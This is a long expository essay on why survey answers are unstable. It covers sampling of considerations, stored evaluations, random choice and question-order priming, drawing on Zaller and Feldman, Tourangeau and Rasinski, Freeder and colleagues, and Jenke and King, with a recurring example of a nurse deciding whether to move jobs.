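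If an assistant asked the nurse about her evenings every Sunday, she might give the same answer each time and could easily mistake that consistency for knowing her own mind. Her position would probably be worse than the last row of the table suggests, because the calculation assumes she recalls considerations at random, and the repeated question would favour considerations on the same side each week.

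In practice n and q tend to rise together. A nurse who has twelve considerations and recalls eight on each occasion must repeat at least four, so r is at least 0.83. A researcher who knows only the correlation can't tell how much of it comes from broad recall and how much from repetition.

Judging from Zaller and Feldman's 1987 interviews, realistic values for n are about 2.9 with the retrospective probe and 3.7 with the stop-and-think probe. With the variances above and no repetition, r would be 0.42 and 0.48. A slight drop in repetition would cancel this small gain. If people repeated 30 percent of their considerations with the retrospective probe, r would be 0.59, and it would be no higher with the stop-and-think probe if they repeated only 22 percent. This may be one reason why making people think harder did not reliably make their answers more stable, which Zaller and Feldman counted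 as a failure of their model. The explanation is tentative because several remarks may express one consideration and the variances are made up.

In the same interviews, people in the retrospective group who raised the same subjects again were the most likely to repeat their answers, though the stop-and-think group showed little sign of this.

People may also remember their earlier answer and repeat it without recalling any reasons. *Estimating Reliability in Cross-National Longitudinal Survey Measures* describes a common way around this problem, which is to interview people at least three times and fit a statistical model that makes no assumptions about memory. But the model assumes that random error is equally large in every round. In the sampling account that error is 4/n, so the assumption fails if being interviewed gets people thinking about the subject and n grows. Extra rounds would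 not reveal repetition either, because a nurse who recalled the same two thoughts in all three interviews would look like one with a firm attitude.

The formula leaves out the errors people make when they interpret the question or choose a response. If those stages added a variance of 1, independently each time, the correlation for eight fresh considerations would drop from 0.67 to 0.40. The extra error could be large, since Jenke and King attribute much of the instability in surveys to randomness that the established explanations do not account for.

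### Thoughts that arrive together

So far we have treated considerations as independent draws. Tourangeau and Rasinski had reason to doubt that memory works this way. They drew on Kristin Luker's interviews with activists on both sides of the abortion debate, who also disagreed about sex roles, the purpose of sex and what parenthood is. Activists probably have tidier views than most people, but Tourangeau and Rasinski found that non-activists' beliefs about abortion also fell into a few clusters by topic rather than along a single scale from for to against.

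*Attitude structure and belief accessibility*, from the same line of research, tested whether the clusters affect recall. Sixty undergraduates grouped statements about abortion and welfare by similarity. The researchers then timed 128 undergraduates as they agreed or disagreed with items based on those statements. People answered faster when an item followed another from the same cluster.

If people had looked up one overall verdict on abortion, any previous question about abortion should have helped equally, so the result is evidence that they were retrieving more specific beliefs. But the items themselves were specific, so they were hard to answer from a general verdict. The experiment supports the retrieval stage of the model and the idea that recalling one belief makes related beliefs easier to recall, but it provides no evidence about averaging. *Belief accessibility and context effects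 in attitude measurement* applied the idea about related beliefs to a telephone survey, with two interviews per person, to test whether earlier questions could change which beliefs people drew on.

Sampling error is much larger when thoughts come in clusters. Suppose all eight thoughts that a nurse recalls on a given day come from one cluster, so that their departures from her true balance have a correlation of 0.5. Sampling error then adds 2.25 to the variance of the answers, compared with 0.5 for eight independent thoughts. If her thoughts a month later come from an unrelated cluster, r is 0.31, slightly less than for two independent thoughts.

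If the later thoughts come from the same cluster, r is 0.92 even if she repeats none of them, but each answer's correlation with her true balance is only about 0.55. She could answer eight questions about her social life in March and eight new ones in April, reach the same conclusion, and reasonably think she had considered the matter from sixteen angles, even though she had left out the pay and the night shifts both times.

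### What simple averaging leaves out

A plain average gives every consideration the same weight. Anderson's theory does not, and the more general rule is:

judgment = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

where each w is the weight of one consideration. Unequal weights shrink the effective size of the sample. If one of the nurse's four thoughts has a weight of 5 and the others have a weight of 1, the luck of the draw matters about as much as it would with 2.3 equally weighted thoughts.

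The weights may also change from day to day. Vincent Sartori, whom Hochschild interviewed about guaranteed incomes, wavered because he could not decide how much weight to give to productivity. He already had both sides in mind, so a fuller sample might not have helped him. Changes in weights are also hard to distinguish from changes in recall. In experiments by Iyengar and colleagues, people who watched more news stories about energy gave President Carter overall ratings closer to their ratings of his energy policy. Tourangeau and Rasinski say these people may have been more likely to think of energy, may have given it more weight, or both.

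People might instead add their considerations, which can give the opposite result. Say the nurse has thought of two advantages of moving, each worth +3, when a question reminds her that the new hospital has a decent canteen, worth +1. If she adds, the total rises from 6 to 7 and the move looks slightly better, but if she averages, the figure falls from 3 to about 2.3 and the move looks worse. Tourangeau and Rasinski's 1988 account allows for either rule. Predicting what a reflection question will do depends on which rule people use, because under averaging even a question about a benefit can put someone off.

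Sometimes a single principle may determine a person's answer. In an experiment by Schuman and Presser, roughly half of Americans said they would let Communist reporters into the United States when that question came first. Nearly three-quarters said so when they had first answered whether a Communist country should admit American reporters. Schuman and Presser think the earlier question made people see the later one as a matter of fairness, and that without it they answered from their feelings about communism.

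Someone who thinks "we have to treat both sides alike" may dismiss their distrust of the Soviet Union as irrelevant rather than average it with fairness. The size of the shift does not prove this, since one strongly favourable thought can also tip an average of two or three. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to know whether, among people who had thought of fairness, answers still varied with how much they disliked communism. If fairness had settled the question for them, their dislike should have made no difference.

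Averaging also assumes that each thought has a fixed value whatever else comes to mind. Zaller and Feldman give an example that suggests otherwise: if someone introduces a woman as a professor, you will notice different qualities in her, and read her mannerisms differently, than if they had introduced her as a mother of four. The description influences what the other observations mean. In *Toward a Formalized Account of Attitudes*, Dalege, Borsboom and colleagues build a theory around such influences, describing an attitude as a network of beliefs, feelings and behaviours that directly affect one another.

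Suppose the nurse learns that the new hospital is badly short of staff. In a plain average, this is one more reason against going. But it also makes the promise of fewer night shifts hard to believe, and makes the higher pay seem like a warning rather than a reward. One question about staffing could therefore change the value of considerations it didn't mention, so she might recall the same reasons as before and reach the opposite decision.

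## Stored evaluations and random choice as rival explanations

In the sampling models, the nurse works out a fresh answer each time a friend asks about the job. But she might already have an answer and recall it. Or her choice might be partly random, so she could have the same thoughts in mind on Monday and Sunday and still answer differently. In either case, a question that changes which considerations come to mind would affect her answer less than the sampling view suggests.

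### Keeping a running evaluation

Suppose the nurse has been dealing with a recruiter at the new hospital. His first call goes well (+3), he answers her emails promptly (+2), and then he forgets an appointment (−2). If she revises her opinion of him each time, she is keeping a running average:

new rating = old rating + (latest impression − old rating) / k

Here k is the number of impressions so far, including the latest. Her rating goes from 3 to 2.5 and then to 1. By spring she has forgotten everything except the missed appointment. If she looks up her stored rating, she will say he is all right, although the only reason she can give counts against him. If she instead works from what she remembers, she will rate him −2.

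Psychologists call the first kind of judgment *on-line* and the second *memory-based*. Reid Hastie and Bernadette Park argued in 1986 that which kind people use depends largely on the task. People who expect to judge someone form an opinion as they learn about that person, and the opinion need not match what they later remember. When the question is unexpected, people have to rely on memory.

Lodge, McGraw and Stroh (1989), in *An Impression-Driven Model of Candidate Evaluation*, tested both accounts on political candidates. The judgment people formed while taking in the information best predicted their evaluation of the candidate. The mix of good and bad points they remembered was a distorted record of what they had read, partly because of stereotypes and partly because they projected views onto the candidate. Lodge, Steenbergen and Brau (1995), in *The Responsive Voter*, found that people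 forgot most of a campaign's content over time but could still recall their overall feeling about each candidate and used it to decide how to vote.

So a voter who cannot explain her choice may still have responded sensibly to dozens of news reports. The reasons she gives an interviewer may be a poor guide to how she made that choice, and the same may be true of Zaller and Feldman's retrospective group.

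The evidence for running evaluations is strongest when people are judging other people. Redlawsk (2002) notes that voters evaluate candidates much as they evaluate anyone else, continuously and as soon as they learn something. Running evaluations are less likely for policies, because they require someone who is trying to form an overall impression, and few people follow the news to form one of "government services". *Individual and contextual variations in political candidate appraisal* describes an experiment that varied how voters received information about candidates, on the theory that less politically sophisticated voters are especially sensitive to this. The context played a critical part in the results, so voters do not always form running evaluations, even of candidates.

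### Stored or constructed

The social psychologist Russell Fazio described an attitude as a link in memory between an object and an evaluation of it. The link can be strong or weak. Most people shown a cockroach feel disgust before they think of any reason for it, but feel nothing when they hear the name of an obscure trade treaty. Fazio measured the strength of the link by how quickly people could say whether they liked something, and found that stating an attitude repeatedly made later answers faster. If several friends ask the nurse about the job every week, she may come to answer quickly and firmly mainly because she has practised.

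Timothy Wilson, Sara Hodges and Norbert Schwarz doubt that people retrieve attitudes in this way. Schwarz describes attitudes as judgments that people form when they need them. On this view, steady answers need only similar considerations to come to mind each time, which is likely if a person's circumstances stay much the same. Fast answers don't prove retrieval either, because someone whose considerations all favor the same answer can rely on the first one that comes to mind.

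Jenke and King point out that repeated answers cannot be used to distinguish the two views, because a lasting disposition and a judgment formed on the spot can produce the same pattern. The recruiter example is a better test, because the nurse's overall rating conflicts with the reasons she remembers. In such cases, Lodge and colleagues' results favour a stored evaluation. A defender of construction can reply that the nurse retrieves the old rating, among other things, when she constructs her answer, which the belief-sampling model allows. The two sides then disagree mostly about how often the old rating outweighs everything else.

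### What averaging many questions reveals

In 2008, the political scientists Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder offered different evidence for lasting opinions. Like Achen, they blamed unstable answers on measurement error, which they reduced by averaging answers to many questions on the same broad subject into one score. These scores were much more stable than answers to single questions. The test-retest correlation also differed only modestly between the best- and worst-informed people, by about 0.15, which suggested that most of the public had stable views on broad subjects such as economic policy.

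Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, went back to a 25-question economic scale that Ansolabehere and his colleagues had used. It came from a survey that interviewed the same Americans in 1992 and 1996. Freeder and colleagues split these people into fifths by their general knowledge of politics and calculated how well scores from the two years matched:

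| Political knowledge | 1 question | 5 questions | 25 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Second fifth | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Middle fifth | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Fourth fifth | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Highest fifth | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

Averaging helps every group, but after 25 questions the least informed are only slightly more consistent than the best informed are after one.

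The sampling view also predicts the improvement from averaging. In the earlier example of nurses with similar job offers, two answers had a correlation of 0.33 if each was an average of two freshly recalled considerations. If each nurse instead answers ten different questions about the move, recalls two new considerations for each, and averages her answers, she has drawn on twenty considerations. The correlation between two such averages rises to 1 / (1 + 4/20), or 0.83, even though the example includes no measurement error. A long series of questions can therefore recover a person's general leaning whether the noise comes from vague wording or from which considerations the person happens to recall.

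Freeder and colleagues make this point with a formula:

answer = true attitude + measurement error + luck of the considerations + noise from not knowing the parties' positions

The last term applies only to people who lack that knowledge. Averaging reduces every kind of noise, so we can't tell from greater stability which kind was present.

### Knowing which positions go together

To separate the sources of noise, Freeder and colleagues measured whether people knew "what goes with what", Converse's phrase for which policy positions belong to which political side. They counted a person as knowing this on an issue if the person placed the more liberal party or candidate to the left of the more conservative one in both interviews.

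When four economic questions from an American survey in 1972 and 1976 were combined into one score, people who placed the candidates correctly on all four had a test-retest correlation of 0.88, against 0.36 for people who got none right. General political knowledge made far less difference, with correlations of 0.57 in the lowest fifth and 0.67 in the highest. Across six four-question scales from Britain and the United States, the average correlation was 0.82 for people who always placed the parties or candidates correctly and 0.34 for people who never did, and adding questions barely raised the correlation for the second group.

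The same person was also about 12 percentage points more likely to stay on one side of an issue when they knew the parties' positions on it. Since this compares people with themselves, it cannot be due to some people being older or generally more careful with surveys.

However, knowledge alone was seldom enough for stable views. On most issues, people who knew their party's position but disagreed with it had unstable views too. The exceptions were some of what political scientists call "easy issues", such as abortion and legalizing marijuana, where even people who disagreed with their party gave stable answers. Freeder and colleagues conclude that only about 20 to 40 percent of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues.

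Some of the instability among respondents who disagreed with their party may come from how Freeder and colleagues classified them. A loyal Democrat who ticks the wrong box by mistake in the first interview counts as disagreeing with her party, and when she ticks the right one four years later, she appears to have changed her mind. Measurement error alone would produce some cases like hers, but it less easily explains why knowing the parties' positions is associated with such a large difference in stability.

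This is good evidence against blaming unstable answers entirely on the questions, but it doesn't establish how people with stable answers reach them. Freeder and colleagues suggest several routes. Voters may adopt their party's position, perhaps because it comes to mind first when someone asks. They may accept only their own side's messages, as in Zaller's model, and so build up a one-sided pool of considerations. Or they may care about an issue and choose a party to match. The first route is close to looking up a stored answer, and the second is sampling from a pool in which nearly every sample leads to the same conclusion.

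### The same question a few minutes later

Jenke and King think both sides of the old argument between Converse and Achen have missed a large part of the explanation. Over three years they ran 59 surveys, most of them online, and used 53 of them to estimate how often people contradict themselves.

In the usual design, people saw a table describing two imaginary candidates by party, age, race, gender, education and personal qualities, and chose one. After a few other pairs they saw the first pair again, usually with the two candidates in reverse order. On average, 23 percent switched. If people had chosen at random, about 50 percent would have switched. A 1948 American study asked people twice, a month apart, how they would vote, and between 11 and 33 percent changed their answer, so the rate does not seem to have fallen in 75 years.

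Asking the same question twice within minutes leaves people almost no time to really change their minds, but they might remember their first answer. Jenke and King cite an earlier project with the same design in which none of 9,472 people mentioned seeing a repeated question. They also report in their *Supplementary Appendix* (2026) that people who said they remembered the pair were no better at recalling whom they had chosen.

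To see how random choice produces switching, let p be the chance that a person picks candidate A on any one occasion. If the two choices are independent, the chance of picking A and then B is p(1 − p), and the chance of B and then A is the same. Adding them gives:

chance of switching = 2p(1 − p)

Someone with p = 0.5 switches 50 percent of the time, compared with 37.5 percent at p = 0.75 and 18 percent at p = 0.9. If everyone in the surveys were equally decided, a switching rate of 23 percent would mean that each person picked their favourite about 87 percent of the time. But the average would also be 23 percent if 46 percent of people tossed coins and the rest never switched, which is close to Converse's starkest account. The average alone is therefore not enough to distinguish a population of mildly inconsistent people from a mixture of very inconsistent and perfectly consistent ones.

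The formula also applies to sampling. If the nurse with eight considerations for moving and four against answers from one chosen at random, p is 2/3, and she has a 44 percent chance of giving opposite answers on two independent occasions.

### Did the cues matter?

If Zaller and Feldman are right that people switch answers because different cues bring different considerations to mind, then showing people the same cue before both askings should make their answers steadier. Jenke and King tested this in a survey of 1,037 people. Some groups read quotations from both Republicans and Democrats on the importance of young leaders, of morally upright leaders, or of diverse leaders. Another group read statistics on how few women hold political office. These participants saw their group's material before each of the two choices and said whether they agreed with it. A smaller survey used a pair of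 candidates as the cue.

The cues made almost no difference to the rate of switching, but they did seem to affect the choices themselves. Compared with the control group, people who had read about young leaders picked candidate A 11.3 percentage points less often at the first asking, and people who had read about women in office picked A 10.8 points less often at the second. Only these two of the eight comparisons were statistically significant, so they would be weak evidence by themselves, but many other experiments have found that earlier questions can shift answers.

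The two results are compatible, because a cue that lowers someone's p from 0.6 to 0.5 shifts their choices by 10 percentage points but raises their chance of switching only from 48 to 50 percent. Cues can therefore push a group's answers in one direction without being the reason individuals contradict themselves.

This is a problem for the sampling view if shifting cues are supposed to be the main source of instability. But the test has limits. People in the control group had also seen an ordinary pair of candidates just before each time they were asked, so their cues were already fairly similar. The age cue had an effect the first time and almost none the second, which suggests that repeating a cue did not reliably bring the same thoughts to mind. If the five groups were about equal in size, the survey could easily have missed a change in switching of less than about 8 points, a third of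 the total.

The screen also showed the candidates' qualities, so people needed to search their memories less than the teacher did when an interviewer mentioned government services. They could still sample by looking at different parts of the table. Jenke and King tracked the eyes of 609 people by webcam and found that those whose gaze took very different paths on the two occasions were more likely to switch. They may have noticed different facts each time, but inattentive people might both look around more erratically and answer more carelessly.

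Attention affects how often people switch. In one experiment, people who had two seconds to choose switched about half the time, while those who had six seconds switched 26 percent of the time. In other surveys, people who said they were very preoccupied with their own worries switched 13 percentage points more often than people with nothing on their minds. Jenke and King suspect that worries increase switching by taking up time. When they asked people what their minds had wandered to, at most 5 percent of the thoughts could conceivably have influenced the answer.

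### Choosing at random with the odds in plain view

Another set of experiments removed most of the need for recall. Jenke and King told people only that two candidates, A and B, were running for each of four offices, and that each time A had a three in four chance of being the better choice "for you and the country". Someone who wanted the best chance of being right would vote for A all four times, but 45 percent of people did not follow such a rule.

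Variations on this experiment made B more likely to be the better choice, changed the odds, included a check that people had understood the instructions, or let people divide ten votes between two candidates. Across eight surveys, 45 to 66 percent of people chose in a way that Jenke and King class as *stochastic*, meaning partly random. The average was 50.5 percent.

One common pattern of this kind is *probability matching*, in which people choose A about as often as A is likely to be better. If A is better 75 percent of the time, a person who always picks A will be right 75 percent of the time, but someone who picks A three times in four will be right only 62.5 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

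These results suggest that answers can vary even when people see the same information. Some of the variation may be deliberate rather than random, though. A person who votes for A three times and B once might be hedging, and someone who splits ten votes seven to three may be expressing how confident they are.

Jenke and King also found that about 20 percent of people switched between candidates who differed in every listed respect, including party. They take this as evidence that near-ties cannot explain most switching. But a voter can still rate two such candidates about equally if she likes one's party and the other's character.

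Jenke and King treat random choice and sampled considerations as compatible, listing an average of whatever considerations happen to be salient as one possible source of the randomness. *Noise in Cognition* (2024) proposes that the brain reasons about probabilities by sampling possibilities, with randomness driving the search. If so, some apparently random choices result from sampling. The paper also describes mental noise as correlated over long stretches, which would make two answers given minutes apart less independent than 2p(1 − p) assumes.

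### Which opinions fit which account

The stored-evaluation explanation fits best where people have had reason to form an overall judgment and have used it often, as with parties and with politicians they have followed for years. A single question about which party Americans identify with typically has a test-retest correlation of 0.75 to 0.85, about as high as that of the 25-question economic scale among the better informed. Answers on abortion are also unusually stable, but a one-sided pool of considerations would explain that equally well.

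Sampling is a more convincing explanation for questions that touch several concerns a person has never had to reconcile, such as the 1987 question about government services. Random choice best explains quick decisions with little at stake, such as picking between imaginary candidates. In those decisions, people have the facts in front of them and still contradict themselves within minutes.

Sampling and random choice can both explain why people answer hard questions inconsistently. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) presented people with the same moral scenarios repeatedly and found that their answers were less stable on the more difficult ones. People also disagreed with each other more on the scenarios where individuals were less consistent. Strong considerations on both sides would make someone who samples them waver, and would make someone choosing at random about equally likely to pick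 either option.

One person can fit different accounts at different times. In March, while the nurse is weighing the offer, she may have a settled opinion of the recruiter but only a shifting set of thoughts about the move, so a question about her evenings could easily change what she says about moving. By June, after explaining her decision to a dozen relatives, she may repeat the same answer whenever she is asked.

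## How a question changes which considerations come to mind

Asking the nurse about her evenings could change what she says about her job a minute later, even though the question expresses no opinion about the job. Tourangeau and Rasinski explain such effects with a theory in which memory is a network of linked ideas. When a person recalls one idea, activation spreads to the ideas linked to it and makes them easier to recall for a while. Psychologists call this process *spreading activation* and its effect on later recall *priming*. In memory experiments, people who have just said whether a list they learned included fruit are quicker to say whether it included "apple".

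The nurse deliberately pictures her evenings in the new city, but the picture automatically makes related thoughts easier to recall, and she won't notice this happening. Imagining the empty flat brings her friends and her mother closer to mind. If someone then asks whether she will take the job, those considerations will come to mind more easily than the pay and the night shifts, and her sample will probably contain too many of them.

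Suppose she has eight considerations for moving and four against, and the question makes each of the four twice as likely to come to mind as each of the eight. If she answers from a single consideration, her chance of saying yes falls from 67 percent to 50 percent. A colleague with eleven considerations for moving and one against would fall only from 92 percent to 85 percent, and someone with twelve for and none against would say yes either way.

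Earlier questions can also affect answers in ways that have little to do with recalling reasons. The questions about inflation that raised support for the Monetary Control Bill seem to have changed what people thought the bill was. Asking the nurse "Did you know that the new hospital charges its staff for parking?" would give her a consideration she didn't have before. Some people have hardly anything to recall, and Wood (1982), in *The retrieval of attitude relevant information from memory*, argued that they base their answer on whatever else is available, such as an argument they have just heard, something they recently did, or what seems socially acceptable.

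### Women's rights, traditional values and abortion

To test whether priming affects opinions, Tourangeau and Rasinski needed a subject on which earlier questions would bring to mind one side's reasons but not the other's. They chose abortion because supporters of legal abortion tend to connect it with women's rights, while opponents mostly don't. Questions about women's rights should therefore make the reasons in favour easier to recall, but not the reasons against.

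In the experiment, reported in 1986, one group answered four questions on women's rights before a question on abortion, another first answered four on traditional values, and a third first answered neutral questions. The researchers scattered these questions among unrelated ones to make the connection less obvious. Support for legal abortion was highest after the questions on women's rights, lowest after those on traditional values, and in between after the neutral ones. A parallel study on welfare spending had similar results.

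This is a *carryover* effect, in which an earlier question moves a later answer towards the thoughts it raised. A *backfire* effect moves the answer away from them.

Tourangeau and Rasinski gave two reasons for thinking that the earlier questions had changed what people recalled rather than how they interpreted the abortion question. First, abortion was a familiar issue and the question was simple. Second, the effect was clearest when the earlier questions were scattered, whereas the inflation questions had raised support for the bill only when they came in a block just before the question about it.

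The second reason has not held up well. *Belief accessibility and context effects in attitude measurement*, the telephone survey from the same line of research, covered abortion, welfare, the "Star Wars" missile defence system, and American aid to the Contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. Before the question on Nicaragua, for instance, some people answered questions about the Vietnam War and others about Cuba. The earlier questions affected answers on three of the four issues, and the effects were strongest when they came in a block immediately before the main question. That is reasonable if activation fades quickly, but it means that scattering the earlier questions cannot be used to tell recall from interpretation. The argument from familiarity still stands, at least for abortion.

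Smith, in *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects*, went back to surveys of this kind from Chicago in 1987 and grouped people by their answers to the earlier questions. Everyone answered two sets of related questions, one before the main question and the other after it. When the main question was about aid to the Contras, one set was about Cuba and the other about Vietnam. When it was about welfare, one set was about economic individualism and the other about the government's responsibilities. The table shows the percentage-point difference in support between people who heard one set first and people who heard the other first.

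| Main question, and the set used to divide people | Less agreement with that set | More agreement with that set |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare, government responsibility | 10 | 26 |
| Welfare, economic individualism | 10 | 18 |
| Contras, Cuba | 9 | 19 |
| Contras, Vietnam | 9 | 19 |

Among people who mostly agreed with the questions on Cuba, 58 percent favoured aid to the Contras when the Cuba questions came first and 38 percent when the Vietnam questions did. In general, the effects were about twice as large among people who agreed with a set of questions as among those who did not. Smith notes that the original researchers had generally reported no such difference.

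The same question can bring different considerations to mind for different people. A question about living near family might remind one nurse of Sunday lunches and another of why she left home.

### Who is susceptible

*Carryover effects in attitude surveys*, a 1989 study of 1,174 people and six issues by Tourangeau and his colleagues, examined whom earlier questions affect most. Before the main question on each issue, people answered questions on either two related subjects or two neutral ones. The earlier questions had larger effects on people who said both that their beliefs about the issue were mixed and that the issue was important to them.

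In Zaller and Feldman's summary, answers in the susceptible groups moved by 19 percentage points on average, while other people's answers did not move. The shifts in these groups were 4 points on abortion, 8 on welfare, 34 on aid to the Contras and 36 on defence spending.

Tourangeau and Rasinski had predicted the effect of mixed beliefs a year earlier, since priming can do little when a person's considerations favor one side. But they had also suggested that people who care about an issue would be harder to influence because they search their memories more thoroughly. The opposite result probably occurred because someone who doesn't care about an issue has few considerations for a question to prime, while someone who cares and is undecided may have plenty on both sides. The nurse is in that second position, and so are most people who want help with a major decision.

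The 19-point shift was among the susceptible groups only, so the shift for the whole public must have been smaller. Opinions on abortion, the subject of the original experiment, shifted least, even among people with mixed feelings who thought the issue important. These opinions are unusually stable, as the surveys of 1982 and 1997 showed. The largest shifts were on the Contras and defence spending, which most people probably knew much less about. On those issues, the earlier questions may also have suggested what kind of issue people were being asked about ("another Vietnam"), which is closer to interpretation than to recall.

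The researchers also asked people follow-up questions about their answers, and the replies suggested that the earlier questions had changed how people thought about the issues. This is fairly direct evidence for the recall explanation, although people may have been justifying answers they had already given.

Krosnick and Schuman (1988) tested more generally whether strong attitudes protect people from changes in questions. Their paper, *Attitude Intensity, Importance, and Certainty and Susceptibility to Response Effects*, reported 27 experiments in national surveys that varied the form, wording or context of questions. Zaller and Feldman cite it for the conclusion that such effects affect all types of people. This is consistent with the 1989 result, because having considerations on both sides made people in that study susceptible, and a person can have such a mixture and still feel strongly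 about an issue.

### Questions that direct a search of one's own past

People often judge what they are like by thinking of things they have done, and a question can influence which things they think of. Gerald Salancik and Mary Conway (1975) gave college students lists of religious and antireligious behaviours and asked which described them. One group saw the religious behaviours with the words "on occasion" and the antireligious ones with "frequently", and the other group saw the reverse.

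A student who goes to church a few times a year can honestly agree that he goes on occasion, but not that he goes frequently. The group whose religious statements said "on occasion" therefore agreed with more of them, and afterwards described themselves as more religious. The researchers had assigned students at random, so the two groups had presumably led equally religious lives.

Shelly Chaiken and Mark Baldwin (1981) used the same device with behaviour that helps or harms the environment. The device changed how students saw their own environmental attitudes only if their feelings and beliefs about the environment had been poorly matched beforehand. This fits the 1989 finding on mixed beliefs and suggests the device would have had little effect on a devout student or a firm atheist.

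Failing to remember something can have a similar effect. In a survey in Cincinnati, George Bishop asked some people two difficult questions about their representative in Congress before asking how closely they followed politics. Among those who could answer neither, 21 percent said they followed politics most of the time, compared with 31 percent when the question about following politics came first. Among those who could answer one of the two, the figures were 38 percent and 55 percent. Perhaps people concluded from their own ignorance that they were less interested in politics than they had thought. They may also have been embarrassed to claim a keen interest to an interviewer who had just heard them get the answers wrong.

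Ziva Kunda and colleagues (1993) changed only the direction of the question. They asked some people whether they were happy with their social life and others whether they were unhappy with it. The people asked whether they were happy then rated themselves as happier than the others did.

The two questions ask for the same information, so people who were only reporting a stored evaluation should have given the same rating to both. The usual explanation is that people use what Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha called a *positive test strategy*. To find out whether something is true, they look for cases in which it would be true. Someone wondering whether she is unhappy with her social life looks for lonely weekends and cancelled plans, and almost anyone can find a few. If she wonders instead whether she is happy with it, she looks for and finds good evenings.

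Part of the difference could come from people's tendency to agree with whatever a question suggests. An earlier experiment by Russell Fazio and colleagues (1981) is harder to explain that way. People who had answered questions slanted towards extraversion, such as how they would liven up a party, later described themselves as more extraverted than people who had answered questions slanted towards introversion. They also behaved in a more extraverted way when they met a stranger.

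The nurse could therefore draw different samples from the same pool of considerations when asked "Are you worried about moving?" and "Are you looking forward to moving?", even though both questions are about the move in general and she is free to say no to either.

### Recall, new information or social pressure

Pollsters sometimes include a counterargument in a follow-up question to find out how firmly people hold a position. In a March 2017 poll, they asked people whether private health plans should have to cover maternity care. After supporters heard that some people would have to pay for benefits they do not use, 28 percent gave up their position. Opponents heard that without the requirement, maternity coverage could become unaffordable for people who need it, and 43 percent gave up theirs.

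Across 287 counterarguments in American polls between 1973 and 2018, an average of 38 percent of people gave up their first answer. The figure for individual questions ranged from 2 to 86 percent. These figures include people who moved to "don't know" or refused to answer the second time, so fewer than 38 percent switched to the opposite answer.

Some of them would have changed their answer without hearing any argument. Jenke and King found that about 23 percent switched when they were asked the same two-choice question again. In a 2021 online survey, 2,489 American adults said at the beginning and end how far abortion should be legal, and 23 percent chose a different one of the four options the second time. These questions were too different from the polls' for us to treat the difference between 38 and 23 percent as the effect of the argument. A better estimate would need a group of people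 who were asked each question again without hearing an argument.

A counterargument might remind people of something they knew, tell them something they didn't, or make them feel they should give way. Most people know that insurance makes some customers pay for others' treatment, so that argument was probably a reminder. The claim that maternity cover could become unaffordable may have been new to them.

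The 2021 survey included cases of each. Between the two abortion questions, people also answered questions about particular circumstances and penalties for illegal abortions. One person said that imagining themselves in those situations had persuaded them that abortion should be legal in all cases, which sounds like drawing on values they already held. Another came to favor more restrictions after learning that some people seek abortions because of the sex of the child. But only 77 of the 578 people who changed their answer said the survey was the reason, and people moved in both directions, so much of the change may have been ordinary inconsistency.

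The share of people who changed their answers was about 14 percentage points higher online than in person or on the telephone, after allowing for other differences between the polls. Deference to an interviewer is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, since online surveys have no interviewer to please, although people may also answer them more carelessly. Each earlier counterargument on the same issue raised the share who changed their answers by almost 3 points, perhaps because the arguments added up or because people got tired of resisting.

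The questions on women's rights are a better test of recall because they presented no argument about abortion and so taught respondents little. Social pressure is harder to exclude. William McGuire found in 1960 that asking people about related beliefs could lead them to make those beliefs more consistent, which he called the *Socratic effect*. Someone who has just agreed that women should have equal rights may feel that opposing abortion would look inconsistent, even if no new reason has come to mind.

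Tourangeau and Rasinski point out that pressure to be consistent depends on how a person answered the earlier questions, while priming depends at least partly on having thought about the subject at all. Consistency pressure would therefore predict the larger effects that Smith found among people who agreed with the earlier questions. But people who agree with questions about Cuba probably also have more considerations on that side for the questions to prime. And the shifts of 9 or 10 points among people who mostly disagreed are hard to explain by consistency pressure. Both processes were probably at work, and priming seems necessary to explain the whole pattern.

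### When the effect fails or reverses

People sometimes notice where a thought came from and decide to ignore it. In 1983, Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore found that people's mood, which depended partly on the weather, affected how satisfied they said they were with their lives. The effect disappeared when the interviewer asked about the weather first. Apparently the question made people realise that their mood was a poor guide to their life as a whole.

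If people ignore too much of what earlier questions brought to mind, the effect can reverse. In one of Tourangeau and Rasinski's studies, questions about the government's responsibility for services such as hospitals and roads reduced support for welfare spending when they were asked in a block, but not when they were scattered. Tourangeau and Rasinski suspect that an obvious block makes people suspicious, so they set aside the thoughts it raised. But in the later telephone survey, blocks produced the strongest carryover, so making a cue obvious doesn't reliably prevent it from influencing answers.

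A backfire can also happen because it is good manners in conversation not to repeat what you have just said. In one survey, fewer people called themselves very happy overall after rating the happiness of their marriage. They may have understood the second question as "Aside from your marriage, how happy are you?" Most marriages in the survey were happy, so leaving them out lowered the overall rating. Similarly, people criticised driving standards in general less harshly when they had already criticised young drivers.

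Haberstroh, Oyserman, Schwarz and colleagues (2002) linked the effects of question order to how closely people attend to the norms of conversation. They argued that people who think of themselves mainly in terms of their relationships, which is more common in China than in Germany, pay more attention to what the other person already knows. Question order affected these people differently from people who think of themselves as more independent.

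But the marriage question had the opposite effect in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Among people with very happy marriages, 56 percent said they were very happy overall when the marriage question came first, compared with 48 percent when the general question did. The same two questions can therefore lead people to include their marriage when judging their overall happiness in one survey and leave it out in another. Tourangeau and Rasinski suggest that people may take a general question as a summary if it follows a long series of specific ones.

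Earlier questions can also give people something to compare with. Fewer people say that a married woman who wants no more children should be able to have an abortion if they have just considered a case in which the baby would have a serious defect. Smith found a drop of 13 points both among people who approved of abortion for a birth defect and among those who did not. The second group had no approval to leave out, so their drop can't be explained by people leaving out what they have already said. The first case may have made the married woman's reason look weak by comparison, or made it clear that she had no special medical reason.

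Memories can also serve as comparisons. Fritz Strack and colleagues asked people to recall good or bad events and then rate their present lives. Those who had recalled good events rated themselves as less happy than those who had recalled bad ones, presumably because the present looked dull by comparison. When people recalled the events in vivid detail, the result reversed, apparently because the memories put them in a good or bad mood. If someone asked the nurse about the best year she had spent in her present city, her answer about moving might depend on whether she just named the year or recalled it vividly.

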